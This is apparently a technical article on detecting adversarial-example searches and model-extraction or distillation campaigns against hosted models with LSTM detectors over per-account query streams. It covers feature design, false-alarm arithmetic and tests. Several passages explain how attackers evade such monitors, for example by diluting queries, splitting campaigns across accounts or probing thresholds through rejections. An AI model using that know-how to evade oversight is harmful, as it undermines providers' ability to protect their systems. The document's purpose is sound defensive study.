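# Detecting adversarial attack sequences with an LSTM over the inputs to a cloud inference service

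## Why attacks on a hosted model leave a trail of queries

An inference service is a machine learning model that its owner runs on remote computers and that customers query over a network. A customer sends an input, such as a photograph or a written question, and gets an answer back, usually for a fee, but never receives the model itself. Some customers attack the model by looking for inputs that make it go wrong or by collecting its answers to build a copy. They can learn about the model only by querying it, so an attack usually takes many queries, from hundreds to many millions. All the queries that serve one attack, whether from one account or many, make up a campaign. A provider that records its traffic can try to recognise a campaign while it is still running. One way to do this is with an LSTM (long short-term memory), a neural network that reads a sequence item by item and keeps a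 running memory of what it has read.

### What an outsider can learn from a hosted model

A decade ago, the typical service hosted small models that made predictions from tables of data. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes such services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the smaller firm BigML. A user could upload data, have the provider train a model on it, and open the model to queries. On Google's service, owners who charged others for queries had to charge at least 50 cents per thousand. Today's language model services work on the same principle, but take prompts instead of table rows.

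The US standards institute, NIST (2025), uses the term "query access" for the ability to submit inputs and receive predictions. A black-box attacker has this access and little or no other knowledge of the system, while a white-box attacker knows the training data, the architecture and the settings. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical kind because they use the same interface as ordinary customers. This also gives the defender a chance to detect them, because the provider's logs record every step of a black-box search, whereas a white-box attacker can do all the work on their own computer.

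Services differ in how much information they return for each query. An image classifier may return only the name of a class, such as "dog", which researchers call a hard label, or it may return a soft label, which includes probabilities, such as 0.62 for dog and 0.31 for wolf. Soft labels are useful to honest customers, but especially to attackers, who can use them to tell whether a small change to the picture moved the model closer to a mistake.

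### Probing for an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. In the usual definition, given in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019), an altered version x′ of a natural input x is an adversarial example for a model f if the distance d(x, x′) is below some small limit ε but f(x′) differs from f(x). If ε is small enough, a person looking at an altered photo of a dog still sees the same dog.

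Someone who has the model's weights can calculate the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the picture most increases the model's error. A black-box attacker has to estimate that direction from the model's answers. The attacker sends a batch of copies of the current picture, each with a little random noise, and uses the answers to choose a direction. The attacker then moves the picture a step that way and sends another batch around the new position. Many attacks add a third stage that pulls the picture back toward the model's decision boundary, where the label changes. *Query Provenance Analysis for Robust and Efficient Query-based Black-box Attack Defense* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes this pattern of queries as spreading and advancing, with a cluster of near-copies followed by a short move and then another cluster.

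An attacker can't easily avoid sending similar queries. A gradient describes how the model's output changes near a point, so distant samples are of little use in estimating it, and the steps have to be small because the finished picture must stay close to the original. Hard labels make the attack more difficult because a single class name carries so little information. In the standard settings of NES, a gradient-estimating attack that Chen and colleagues tested, each estimate uses 50 queries around each of four noisy versions of the picture, so the attacker sends 200 nearly identical images before taking a step.

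Chen and colleagues counted the queries needed to attack a classifier of tiny colour photographs that returned only hard labels, with an attacker who wanted one particular wrong answer. NES needed 325,200 queries on average for a single adversarial example, and the Boundary Attack, which searches along the decision boundary, needed 14,720. Both figures varied widely from run to run, and later attacks need fewer queries. Li and colleagues say a successful attack usually takes hundreds to thousands of queries, whereas Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, say that attacks on hard labels often take up to tens of thousands. These estimates can differ this much because the number of queries depends on the attack, on what the service returns and on how specific a mistake the attacker wants.

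Some attacks leave no trail of queries, because adversarial examples often transfer between models. A picture that fools one model will frequently fool another that does the same task, so an attacker can train a private stand-in, attack that, and send only the finished picture to the service. Chen and colleagues concede that no record of queries can reveal this, and they would pair their detector with a separate defence. Lee and colleagues point out that the attacker needs training data close to the target's, and that a stand-in for a complicated model is expensive to build. An attacker without such data can have the target label the stand-in's training inputs, but those queries will appear in the provider's logs.

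### Asking enough questions to copy a model

Model extraction is training a copy of a model from its answers to many queries. Tramèr and colleagues list several motives: to stop paying for queries, to learn something about private training data, or to study a copy of a spam or fraud filter before trying to get past the original.

Their simplest attack shows why the queries have to vary. Logistic regression, a basic classifier, turns an input x with d features into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + β)), where the weights w and the constant β are secret. This can be rearranged as ln(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + β, a linear equation with d + 1 unknowns. An attacker who sees the soft label p gets one such equation per query, and d + 1 of them determine all the unknowns, provided that the inputs differ enough for each equation to add information. A query that nearly repeats an earlier one adds little.

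Tramèr and colleagues tested their attacks on the live services, against models they had trained in their own accounts. They copied a logistic regression on Amazon with 650 queries in 70 seconds, and used a different method to copy a decision tree on BigML with 4,013 queries. Extraction still worked when the soft labels were hidden, but it took up to 100 times as many queries.

Neural networks offer no such simple equations, so the attacker trains a substitute on queries and the target's answers. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) describes the general procedure. The attacker starts with a few natural inputs, has the target label them, trains a first substitute, and uses it to generate synthetic inputs that cover more of the input space. The target labels those as well, and the cycle repeats. Starting with a hundred pictures of handwritten digits and doubling the set ten times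 takes 102,400 queries. With that budget, the best substitute agreed with the target on 97.9% of test digits. On traffic signs, a harder task, agreement reached only 62.5% after about 111,000 queries. One older method of generating inputs began to produce overlapping points, which gave the substitute no new information.

Extraction queries tend to be more spread out than those used to search for an adversarial example. The difference is one of degree, since the synthetic inputs in *PRADA* were themselves altered versions of earlier ones. A detector that looks only for near-copies may happen to catch some extraction, but it will miss a campaign that draws its queries from a broad collection of natural inputs.

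Extraction is called distillation when the copy is a student language model, and it involves more queries. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three rival laboratories. Seven months later, Anthropic's *Countering misuse of AI* (2026) put a single campaign at over 151 million exchanges. An attacker who wants only one narrow skill can use far fewer. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, measured what a small student model gained in school mathematics from campaigns of only 3,000 queries.

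### Judging one input or the whole record

A stateless detector judges each input alone and stores nothing, while a stateful detector keeps a record of past queries and judges new ones against it. Chen and colleagues introduced stateful detection of adversarial examples after defenders had spent years trying, mostly without success, to recognise individual malicious images.

An attack is hard to recognize from a single input. A photograph of a dog with faint speckles could be an attacker's probe or the product of a cheap camera. Two hundred copies of the same photograph, each with different speckles, are more suspicious, but a detector can detect this pattern only if it keeps a record of earlier queries. Model extraction is even harder to recognize from one query. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, note that attackers draw on encyclopedia-like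 text, reading-comprehension questions and medical queries, any of which an ordinary user might send. The attack shows up as a shift in the overall mix of queries. For example, Anthropic published a sample prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show complete reasoning. Nobody would block that prompt on its own, but the company became suspicious because variations of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

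A detector can keep a record of past queries by storing the inputs and measuring how similar each new one is to them, or by compressing them into the running memory of an LSTM. Either way, it can also use the order of the queries. For example, it can check whether each input seems to depend on the answer to the previous one, which can't be detected from a single query.

Storing queries costs money and puts customers' privacy at risk, so Chen and colleagues keep them only for a limited time. An attacker can exploit that limit by spreading a campaign over a long period or among many harmless queries. Harmless customers also send repetitive queries. Lee and colleagues give the example of a surveillance camera, whose successive frames are nearly identical, and Khilar warns that a customer who benchmarks a model from ten accounts looks just like someone distilling it.

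### What to watch, and what to do about an alarm

The designer of a detector has to choose whether it judges single queries, sessions (continuous runs of queries from one user), accounts, or the traffic of the whole service. Chen and colleagues chose accounts, on the assumption that each new one requires something of the attacker, such as a valid credit card or phone number. An attacker who splits a campaign over many accounts may leave too little evidence in any one of them to detect. *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (2017), an early proposal for "machine learning as a service", already estimated how much of a model single users and groups of colluding users could have recovered from the answers they had received. Liu and colleagues leave the choice open by testing a batch of queries, which may come from one account, a group or everyone. Testing more accounts together captures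 more of a distributed attack, but it also includes more harmless traffic, which can hide the attack.

After an alarm, the provider can reject the query, ban the account or have a person review the case. Milder measures include limiting how many queries a customer may send in a given time, as *A Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Distributed Computing Environments* (2025) describes, and requiring suspicious users to prove their identity, as Anthropic can do.

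Rejecting a query is quick, but it lets the attacker learn exactly which query triggered the detector. Li and colleagues explain that an adaptive attacker, who knows of the detector and changes the queries in response, can use these rejections to locate its threshold. Chen and colleagues suggest waiting for a random number of further queries before banning an account, so that the attacker cannot tell which query led to the ban. They treat bans mainly as a way to make attacks more expensive. The unmodified Boundary Attack triggered 288 detections on average before it succeeded, so if each detection closes an account, the attacker needs nearly 300 accounts to produce a single adversarial example. Human review is the gentlest option for customers, but it takes staff time, and how much depends on how often the detector is wrong.

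### Why most alarms can be false

A detector's true positive rate is the share of attacks it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless traffic it flags. Because attackers are rare, most of the alarms can be mistakes even when both rates look excellent.

Suppose a service has 100,000 accounts and 20 of them belong to attackers. The detector has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 0.95 × 20 = 19 attackers. It also flags 1% of the 99,980 harmless accounts, which is about 1,000. Of roughly 1,019 alarms, 19 are real, or under 2%. In general, if a is the share of accounts that attack, the share of alarms that are real is

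TPR × a / (TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)),

where TPR and FPR are the two rates.

A better true positive rate barely helps. If the detector caught all 20 attackers, the share of alarms that are real would rise only to 2%. To make about half the alarms real, the provider would have to cut the false positive rate to 0.02%, or one harmless account in 5,000. The example does not exaggerate how rare attackers are. Khilar notes that 50 colluding accounts would make up 0.05% of a service with 100,000, and with the same detector fewer than one alarm in 20 would then be real. Automatically banning every flagged account would remove about a thousand paying customers to stop some 50 attackers.

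A false positive rate is also hard to interpret without knowing its unit, such as queries or weeks. Chen and colleagues set theirs at 0.1% of queries, and acknowledge that a real service might need a lower rate. At 0.1%, a customer who uploads a thousand ordinary pictures should expect one false flag, which is a serious problem if one flag closes the account. Khilar gives a single verdict on the whole service, with a short list of accounts to review, and aims for a false alarm in at most 1% of weeks. This is the same 1% as in the example above, but because it is counted in weeks, it amounts to about one false alarm every two years.

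## How an LSTM reads a stream of queries

An LSTM detector keeps a short numerical summary of what each account has sent so far. After each new query, the detector updates the summary and uses it to estimate how likely the account is to be attacking the model. The detector is a separate network from the model it protects. Customers never see its estimates, only what the provider does in response.

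*ATOM* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector of this kind for hosted models that classify nodes in a graph, such as papers in a citation database. It uses a GRU (gated recurrent unit), a simpler relative of the LSTM. Payment companies and security researchers had already worked out much of the practical engineering when they faced the same problem with card transactions and computer logs.

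### Sorting the stream by account

A busy service receives queries from thousands of customers at once, so hundreds of other customers' queries may arrive between two consecutive queries from one attacker. An LSTM processing all queries in arrival order would have to retain information about the attack through all that unrelated traffic. The provider therefore sorts the queries by account and keeps a separate LSTM memory for each account.

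*Interleaved Sequence RNNs for Fraud Detection* (Branco, Abreu and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that stores a separate memory, called a state, for each payment card. When a transaction arrives, the system feeds it to a recurrent neural network along with the card's state. The network returns a fraud score and an updated state, which the system saves for the card's next transaction. A new card starts with a state of zeros, and all cards share the same network weights. Because the system never rereads a card's history, the time to score a transaction doesn't grow with the number of earlier ones.

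An inference service can use account names in place of card numbers. It could also reset the LSTM's state at the start of every session, which saves storage but loses the customer's earlier activity. To follow an attacker who uses several accounts, it could keep one state for a group of related accounts, such as those that share a payment method, but this would mix in harmless customers' queries.

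### Turning a query into numbers

At each step an LSTM takes in a fixed-length list of numbers, called a feature vector, so the provider must convert each query into one. The most direct description of a query is an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from the input so that similar inputs get similar lists. The provider can add measurements of how the query relates to earlier ones, how the model answered it, and when it arrived.

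| Feature | What it could reveal | Harmless traffic that can look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the input | Unusual subject matter, or a steady sweep across many subjects to train a copy | A customer starting a new project |
| Distance to recent queries | Clusters of near-copies from a search for an adversarial example | Frames from a fixed camera |
| Change since the last query | Small steps of regular size | A draft that its writer edits and resubmits |
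| The model's output and confidence | Inputs that gather near a decision boundary, or confidence that falls query by query | Blurred or ambiguous pictures |
| Time between queries | A program that sends each query as soon as it has the last answer | Almost any automated business process |
| Volume | The thousands of answers that extraction needs | A popular app built on the service |

No single row of the table separates attackers from customers. The detector uses a neural network because it can learn combinations, such as near-identical queries that arrive quickly while the cloud model's confidence falls.

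Cheng and colleagues take their embedding from the protected model itself. A query in their setting asks about one point in the graph. They average the model's internal representations of that point and its neighbours, and scale the result by how well connected that part of the graph is. If eₜ is the embedding of query number t, the change since the last query is δₜ = eₜ − eₜ₋₁. They blend the two into a single input,

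xₜ = gₜ ⊙ δₜ + (1 − gₜ) ⊙ eₜ,

where ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry and gₜ is a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh for each query. Where an entry of gₜ is near 1, the network uses the change; where it is near 0, it uses the query itself.

Computing the change since the last query takes little computation, because the provider has to keep only one earlier embedding, but a single unrelated query between two similar ones can hide their similarity. Measuring the distance to recent queries avoids this problem, but the provider then has to store a buffer of recent embeddings alongside the LSTM's state. Chen and colleagues trained a separate network to measure this kind of similarity.

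A service that returns only a class name still computes class probabilities, or soft labels, internally, so the provider's detector can use them even though the attacker never sees them. Lee and colleagues build their detector around how soft labels change over time.

Recurrent networks treat their steps as evenly spaced, so timing has to be supplied as a separate feature. Branco and colleagues point out that ten identical payments in ten seconds are more suspicious than ten spread over ten days, so they give the network the time since the card's previous transaction. For the first transaction on record, they use a typical long interval, such as 30 days. They standardize this feature and clip values more than about three standard deviations from the mean.

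An LSTM can in principle learn to count, so it may not need query volume as a separate feature. Branco and colleagues gave their network no hand-built totals such as "payments in the last 24 hours", and it beat a conventional system that had about 100 of them on most measures. They also mention an earlier study in which such totals did help an LSTM, though its sequences were only five or ten payments long. For a campaign that lasts weeks, a running total of queries is probably worth including.

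### What the gates do

An LSTM carries two lists of numbers from one query to the next. The cell state c is its long-term memory, and the hidden state h is the part of that memory that the rest of the network can use. Villarreal-Vasquez, Modelo-Howard and colleagues, in *Hunting for Insider Threats Using LSTM-based Anomaly Detection*, whose LSTM looks for intruders in computer logs, write the update in its usual form:

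```
f_t = σ(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t−1} + b_f)        forget gate
i_t = σ(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t−1} + b_i)        input gate
o_t = σ(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t−1} + b_o)        output gate
g_t = tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t−1} + b_c)     candidate memory
c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ g_t             new cell state
h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)                       new hidden state
```

Here x_t is the feature vector of the current query, and h_{t−1} and c_{t−1} are the two lists carried over from the previous query. (The candidate memory g_t is unrelated to the blending weights in Cheng and colleagues' formula.) The matrices W and U and the lists b hold the weights, which are learned in training and then stay the same for every account. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so it works as a dial, while tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1.

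The equation for c_t updates the memory. It multiplies each entry of the old memory by the matching entry of the forget gate, so a gate value of 1 keeps the entry unchanged and a value of 0 erases it. It then adds the candidate memory, scaled by the input gate. The output gate sets how much of the result passes into h_t, which is used to compute the attack score and the gates at the next query.

Because every gate depends on both the current query and the hidden state, the same query can have different effects in different contexts. Suppose a cell has learned to track repetition. An ordinary photograph might leave its input gate shut and its forget gate near 1, so the memory stays unchanged. A near-copy of an earlier photograph would open the input gate and raise the stored count. Nobody programs this behaviour; it emerges in training if it helps the network separate attacks from harmless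 traffic.

*LSTM* (2015) compared LSTM variants and found that removing the forget gate significantly hurt performance on all three datasets tested. A GRU also has gates that control forgetting, but it keeps one state instead of the LSTM's two. Branco and colleagues tried both designs on card fraud, found little difference, and chose the GRU because a single state is easier to manage.

### From a score to an alarm

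The last part of the detector turns the hidden state into an attack score,

pₜ = σ(w · hₜ + b),

where w and b are further weights from training. Branco and colleagues use several layers here, and also pass the current transaction straight to them. The memory then doesn't have to store details that matter only for the present decision.

The simplest rule raises an alarm when pₜ exceeds a threshold. The provider can choose the threshold by running the detector on harmless traffic and measuring how often each candidate value would cause a false alarm.

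A stricter rule waits for several high scores in a row. *Early detection of Crossfire attacks using deep learning* (Misra, Tan and colleagues, 2018) applied such a rule to attacks that flood chosen internet links with innocent-looking traffic. An LSTM classified the traffic once a minute, and the system raised an alarm only after seven consecutive positives. In simulated traffic, this rule made the detector almost perfectly accurate but delayed detection by up to 13 minutes.

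An LSTM's scores are not independent, because unusual material that raised one score remains in memory when the next query is scored. The false alarm rate of a rule that requires seven high scores in a row therefore can't be found by multiplying the rates for single queries. If each harmless query had a 1% chance of a high score, multiplication would give one false alarm in 10¹⁴ tries, but the true rate could be very different, so a provider has to measure it on real traffic. The delay from waiting for seven high scores matters little in a campaign of 100,000 queries. A bigger weakness is that harmless queries mixed into an attack may keep breaking the run, unless the memory keeps the score high through them.

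Cheng and colleagues train the decision by reinforcement learning instead of using a fixed threshold, rewarding correct verdicts and penalizing mistakes. The penalty is larger for missing an attacker than for accusing a harmless user, and largest for giving nearly every user the same verdict. Those weights may suit a test set with many attackers, but on a real service, where perhaps one account in several thousand is hostile, a provider would probably have to penalize false accusations much more heavily.

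### Training with or without examples of attacks

One way to train the detector is to show it complete sequences with labels, y = 1 for attacks and y = 0 for harmless accounts. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

L = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)],

which is small when the score p is close to the label and grows steeply when the network is confidently wrong.

Few providers have many confirmed attacks to train on, so they may have to simulate some. Cheng and colleagues used three algorithms from active learning, a field that studies which examples are most worth labelling, because an attacker who wants to copy a model with few queries has the same aim. They ran these algorithms against the target, kept only the sequences that produced a good enough copy, and mixed them with normal sequences. A network trained this way learns how those three algorithms behave, so it may miss an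 attacker who picks queries differently.

The rarity of attacks also makes training harder. One of Branco and colleagues' datasets had one fraudulent payment for every 7,000 legitimate ones, and a network can achieve very high accuracy on such data by approving everything. They made sure that 5% of the cards in each training batch had at least one fraudulent payment. A network trained on such an enriched mix will tend to score ordinary traffic too high, so the provider should set the threshold using traffic in its natural proportions. Branco and colleagues also let some events update the state without scoring them. An inference service could do the same with sign-ins or changes of payment method.

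The alternative is to train on harmless traffic alone. The LSTM learns to predict the next event, and the provider treats badly predicted events as suspicious. Villarreal-Vasquez and colleagues recorded the activity of PowerShell, a Windows scripting tool, on 30 machines in normal use and reduced it to a vocabulary of 175 events. At each step, their LSTM gives every event a probability of coming next, and the system flags the event that occurs if it is not among the likely ones. Letting the number of likely events vary from step to step worked better than fixing it in advance.

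This approach needs no examples of attacks, so it could catch a new attack. But it is harder to apply to an inference service, because customers can send any picture or question, whereas programs follow fairly regular paths. Without a vocabulary of 175 events, the provider would have to group embeddings into a manageable number of types, or have the LSTM predict the next embedding and measure the prediction error.

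A detector that flags only high prediction error could also miss a search for an adversarial example. Such a search sends hundreds of near-copies in a row, and once it is under way, the next near-copy may be easier to predict than an ordinary customer's next picture. The provider would need to flag unusually low prediction error as well, or include a feature that measures repetition directly.

Unusual events are often harmless. In Villarreal-Vasquez and colleagues' test, the system flagged 254 harmless events along with 287 malicious ones, which they acknowledge could be a lot for security staff to review. An explanation alongside the score helps. *Deep Learning for Unsupervised Insider Threat Detection in Structured Cybersecurity Data Streams* (2017) describes an LSTM detector, also trained without labels, whose scores can be broken down for an analyst into contributing factors, such as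 an abnormal number of file uploads between 6 p.m. and midnight.

Both kinds of training can use the same method to set the alarm threshold. Liu and colleagues, whose detector is not an LSTM, calibrate theirs by comparing batches of harmless traffic with each other to measure how much ordinary traffic varies. The provider has to be fairly sure that this traffic is harmless, because the detector will learn to treat any undetected attack campaign in it as normal.

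### How much history the memory can use

A deployed LSTM can keep updating an account's state indefinitely, but training on long sequences takes too much memory, because the computer has to trace each error back through every earlier step to work out how each weight contributed to it. Engineers therefore truncate training by cutting sequences into pieces and tracing errors back only within a piece. Villarreal-Vasquez and colleagues used pieces of 64 events. Branco and colleagues trained on up to several hundred past payments per card. Going beyond 150 payments brought no improvement on one dataset, while the best length on the other was 400.

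Truncation makes it hard for the network to learn connections that span more than one piece. If the queries that reveal an attack are always 500 apart, no 64-query training piece will contain two of them. The state can still carry older information forward. Villarreal-Vasquez and colleagues tested single events, giving the network progressively more of the history before each one. For one event, the classification was still changing at 648 steps of history, about ten times the length of a training piece.

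Events hundreds of steps back can affect the LSTM's verdict, but that is not necessarily useful. The LSTM classified that event as harmless with 551 earlier events, anomalous with 587, harmless again with 619, and anomalous with 648. A detector that behaves like this could flag a customer or not depending on where the record starts.

The designer can partly control the length of the memory. According to *The unreasonable effectiveness of the forget gate* (2018), a cell whose forget gate stays around 1 − 1/T has a memory of about T steps. In *Can recurrent neural networks warp time?*, Tallec and Ollivier (2018) use this relation to choose starting values. Since σ(ln(T − 1)) = 1 − 1/T, setting the forget gate's constant b_f to ln(T − 1) gives a cell a memory of about T steps before training begins. For T = 100, that is ln 99, or about 4.6. They draw T at random for each cell, up to some maximum,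 so the network starts with a range of memory lengths, which training can change. *Time-Warping Recurrent Neural Networks for Transfer Learning* (2026) reviews later theoretical work that also finds that the forget gate largely determines an LSTM's time scale.

Storing a state for every account takes little space. The GRU in *Predictive Precompute with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) keeps a list of 128 numbers (512 bytes) per user and needs one database lookup per prediction. An LSTM of the same size keeps two such lists (1,024 bytes), so 100,000 accounts would take about 100 megabytes, and 100 million accounts about 100 gigabytes. Branco and colleagues saw no benefit from states of more than 128 numbers. Their system took about four milliseconds per payment on average, which would be hard to notice next to the time a large model takes to answer.

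Without a stored state like the LSTM's, a system must either discard part of the history or process all of it again whenever something new happens, as *USE* (2024) explains in a paper on modelling users' behaviour. Keeping the network's internal numbers for every past step is worse still. *SeqFold* (2026) calculates that this can take about two million numbers for one user with 2,000 recorded actions, or 8,000 times as many as the LSTM's 256.

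Even small states add up on a service with many dormant accounts, so Branco and colleagues delete old states when they reach a limit on age or storage space. An attacker who leaves an account inactive for long enough can therefore return with its history erased. Retraining the detector may also make stored states unusable, because the old weights produced them. *Predictive Precompute with Recurrent Neural Networks* suggests training the new version to start from the existing states, but the system's developers had not tried this in production.

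### A worked example with one memory cell

A made-up detector with a single memory cell shows what is at stake in the choice of memory length. Let the memory after query t be

mₜ = a × mₜ₋₁ + dₜ,

where dₜ is 1 if the query is a near-duplicate of an earlier one and 0 if it isn't. The factor a does the job of the forget gate, but its value is fixed. The alarm goes off when m reaches 8. For simplicity, every attack query counts as a near-duplicate, including the first.

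With a = 0.95, the memory loses 5% of its value at each query. In an unbroken attack it grows as 1, 1.95, 2.85 and so on. After n queries it is (1 − 0.95ⁿ)/0.05, which is 7.4 at the ninth query and 8.03 at the tenth, when the alarm goes off.

If only every fifth query belongs to the attack, the memory is multiplied by 0.95⁵, or about 0.77, between one attack query and the next. It never exceeds 1/(1 − 0.95⁵), or about 4.4, which is too low to trigger the alarm however long the attack lasts.

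Raising a to 0.99 makes the memory last about five times as long. The diluted attack now sets off the alarm at its tenth near-duplicate, which is query 46. But a harmless customer who sends one near-duplicate in every ten queries, perhaps by resubmitting photographs after cropping them, also sets off the alarm, because the memory for that customer climbs towards 1/(1 − 0.99¹⁰), or about 10.5.

| Account | a = 0.95 | a = 0.99 |
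|---|---|---|
| Attack, every query a near-duplicate | Alarm at query 10 | Alarm at query 9 |
| Attack, one near-duplicate in five | Peaks near 4.4, no alarm | Alarm at query 46 |
| Harmless, one near-duplicate in ten | Peaks near 2.5, no alarm | False alarm at query 141 |

The provider could keep *a* at 0.99 and raise the alarm level to 11. That would stop flagging the harmless customer and still catch the diluted attack, but not until query 76. It would miss a campaign with one attack query in ten, because the detector cannot distinguish that campaign from the harmless customer without another feature, such as the model's confidence.

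The memory in this example fades only when a query arrives. Waiting a week leaves it unchanged, but an attacker can weaken it by sending harmless queries. Real detectors can account for waiting if they have a feature for the time between queries.

A trained LSTM computes its forget gate anew at each query, so the value of a can vary. A cell can keep its memory almost intact through ordinary queries and add to it when a suspicious one arrives. The LSTM also has many cells with different time scales. Tallec and Ollivier show that inserting a few blanks between the items of a sequence can make an easy task impossible for a recurrent network without gates, while their gated networks learned to skip evenly spaced blanks without error. But blanks are easy to recognise, and an attacker's filler may be real questions from a real customer's work. The example with a single value of a therefore shows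 a trade-off in every such detector between remembering long enough to catch diluted attacks and forgetting fast enough to avoid flagging repetitive customers. It doesn't set a limit on how well a trained LSTM can manage that trade-off.

### The detector can be fooled too

An LSTM detector is itself a neural network, so adversarial inputs can make it misclassify queries. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) showed this weakness in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, using an LSTM that classified film reviews as positive or negative. They used the network's gradients to choose which words to change and what to replace them with. The reviews averaged 71 words, and changing about 9 words in each made the LSTM misclassify all 2,000 reviews in its training set.

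Security detectors can also be fooled by small changes to their input. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Raj, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) describes an LSTM trained to classify network traffic as harmless or as one of eleven types of attack. It was right 99.4% of the time on unaltered data. Small deliberate changes to the measurements that describe each connection cut this to 68.6%, and changes ten times as large cut it to 29.6%.

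These figures are closer to a worst case than to a forecast for an inference service. Raj and colleagues assumed an attacker with full access to the detector's weights, and they altered the measurements directly, without checking that real traffic could produce the altered values. Their LSTM also treated each connection as a sequence of one step, so the experiment did not test its ability to remember earlier steps.

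An attacker normally can't see the detector's weights or scores. The attacker's queries must also still work for the attack, and a change that makes a query look harmless to the detector may make the model's answer useless for estimating a gradient.

Secrecy is only a partial protection because inputs that fool one detector may fool another. Raj and colleagues used a neural network to make altered inputs, then gave them to a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, without using any knowledge of the forest's internals. The forest's accuracy fell from 99.98% to about 27%. An attacker with similar traffic data could likewise build a detector to practice on.

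Query volume is the hardest feature to disguise. An attacker who needs 100,000 answers to copy a model has to send 100,000 queries. The attacker may be able to make each account look ordinary, but sending fewer queries from each one requires more accounts.

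## What tests of LSTM detectors have shown

Researchers have tested LSTMs on network traffic, computer logs and card payments, but very rarely on the queries that customers send to an inference service. In the clearest test of that kind, the LSTM was a baseline for a new design, and it missed about half of the attackers. LSTMs have sometimes done much better on other kinds of data, but the attackers in those tests were not trying to evade them.

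### The direct evidence

The abstract of *Attacks on ML Systems* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) outlines a way of analysing the security of machine learning systems. It mentions neither an LSTM nor a test of a detector, although the paper's subtitle mentions attack mitigation. *Proactive Detection of Query-based Adversarial Scenarios in NLP Systems* does present a detector, a model that looks for suspiciously similar sequences of queries to a text classifier, with a detection rate of over 99.9% against several attacks. But the abstract doesn't identify the model as an LSTM, and a detection rate alone doesn't show how many harmless customers a detector would flag.

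The direct test comes from Cheng and colleagues, who studied extraction from graph models. They set up a small target model for each of five public datasets, three of research papers linked by citations and two of linked web pages. Each query names one paper or page, and the service returns its predicted class. The user can also see the item's immediate neighbours. The detector has to decide from the sequence of queries whether the user is trying to copy the model. Cheng and colleagues ran their own system, which uses a modified GRU, and then replaced the GRU with other networks, including an LSTM.

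They scored each detector by F1, which combines the true positive rate R with the precision P, the share of alarms that are real:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

| F1 score (%) | Wisconsin (web) | Cornell (web) | Cora (papers) | Citeseer (papers) | PubMed (papers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 53 | 49 | 58 | 57 | 54 |
| Recurrent network without gates | 66 | 52 | 58 | 59 | 61 |
| Transformer | 73 | 60 | 55 | 70 | 62 |
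| Full system with a standard GRU | – | – | 81 | 72 | 75 |
| Full system with the modified GRU | 81 | 90 | 87 | 79 | 83 |

The LSTM caught between 44% and 57% of attackers, while the full system caught 86% to 96%. The LSTM's results also varied widely, by 17 points either way on PubMed.

These scores are poor. If half of the test users were attackers, a detector that flagged everyone would have an F1 of 67%. The LSTM did learn something, because its figures for Cora imply a precision of about 66%. But with equal numbers of attackers and customers, it would have flagged 51% of the attackers and 26% of the customers, which is too many false alarms for any provider to act on.

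The test is weaker evidence against LSTMs in general. LSTMs and GRUs are similar, and Branco and colleagues found little difference between them on card fraud, yet here a standard GRU beat the LSTM by 15 to 23 points. The GRU version kept a component that feeds earlier verdicts back into the memory, but removing that component from the full system lowered performance by only 3 to 5 points. The LSTM may have been tuned less, as baselines often are.

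In tests by Cheng and colleagues, the way each query was described affected performance more than the design of the gates did. Replacing their embedding, which reflects how well connected an item is, with a simple average lowered the full system's performance by 18 to 28 points. Replacing the modified GRU with a standard one lowered it by only 6 to 8 points. A provider building an LSTM detector should probably work on the features first.

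Cheng and colleagues also tested how early the detectors work by showing them a quarter, half, three quarters and all of each sequence. After a quarter, all the detectors performed about equally because they had too little information. Their system outperformed the others as more queries came in, but by that point an attacker running an extraction campaign may have collected much of what they need.

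These tests used only simulated queries, and each attacker used one account. Cheng and colleagues leave tests on real industrial traffic and on attackers with several accounts to future work.

### Evidence from other streams

The remaining evidence is by analogy, from three studies between 2018 and 2022 that ran LSTMs over streams of network traffic or computer activity. As on an inference service, many individual items looked harmless, and the attack showed up in the pattern across them.

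Misra and colleagues simulated a Crossfire attack, in which many hijacked computers each send a small amount of ordinary traffic to public servers until the combined traffic overloads a link the servers depend on. Their detector read the traffic at 80 servers once a minute, in 64-minute windows, using two stacked LSTM layers of 64 units each.

In *Zero-day DDoS Attack Detection*, a university course project, Boeder and Januchowski (2022) trained a four-layer LSTM on 1998 recordings of denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a computer with traffic. They tested it on attacks from 2017 to see whether it would recognise types it had not seen in training, and later on attacks from 2019.

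Villarreal-Vasquez and colleagues tested their log reader on a four-day break-in staged by security experts. The experts started with an ordinary user's account on one computer, stole passwords from its memory, explored the network, and copied files out of it.

### How much history the detector needs

Boeder and Januchowski varied how much packet history their LSTM received. Its best version caught 49% of attack packets when given one packet at a time and 61% when given the last 16.

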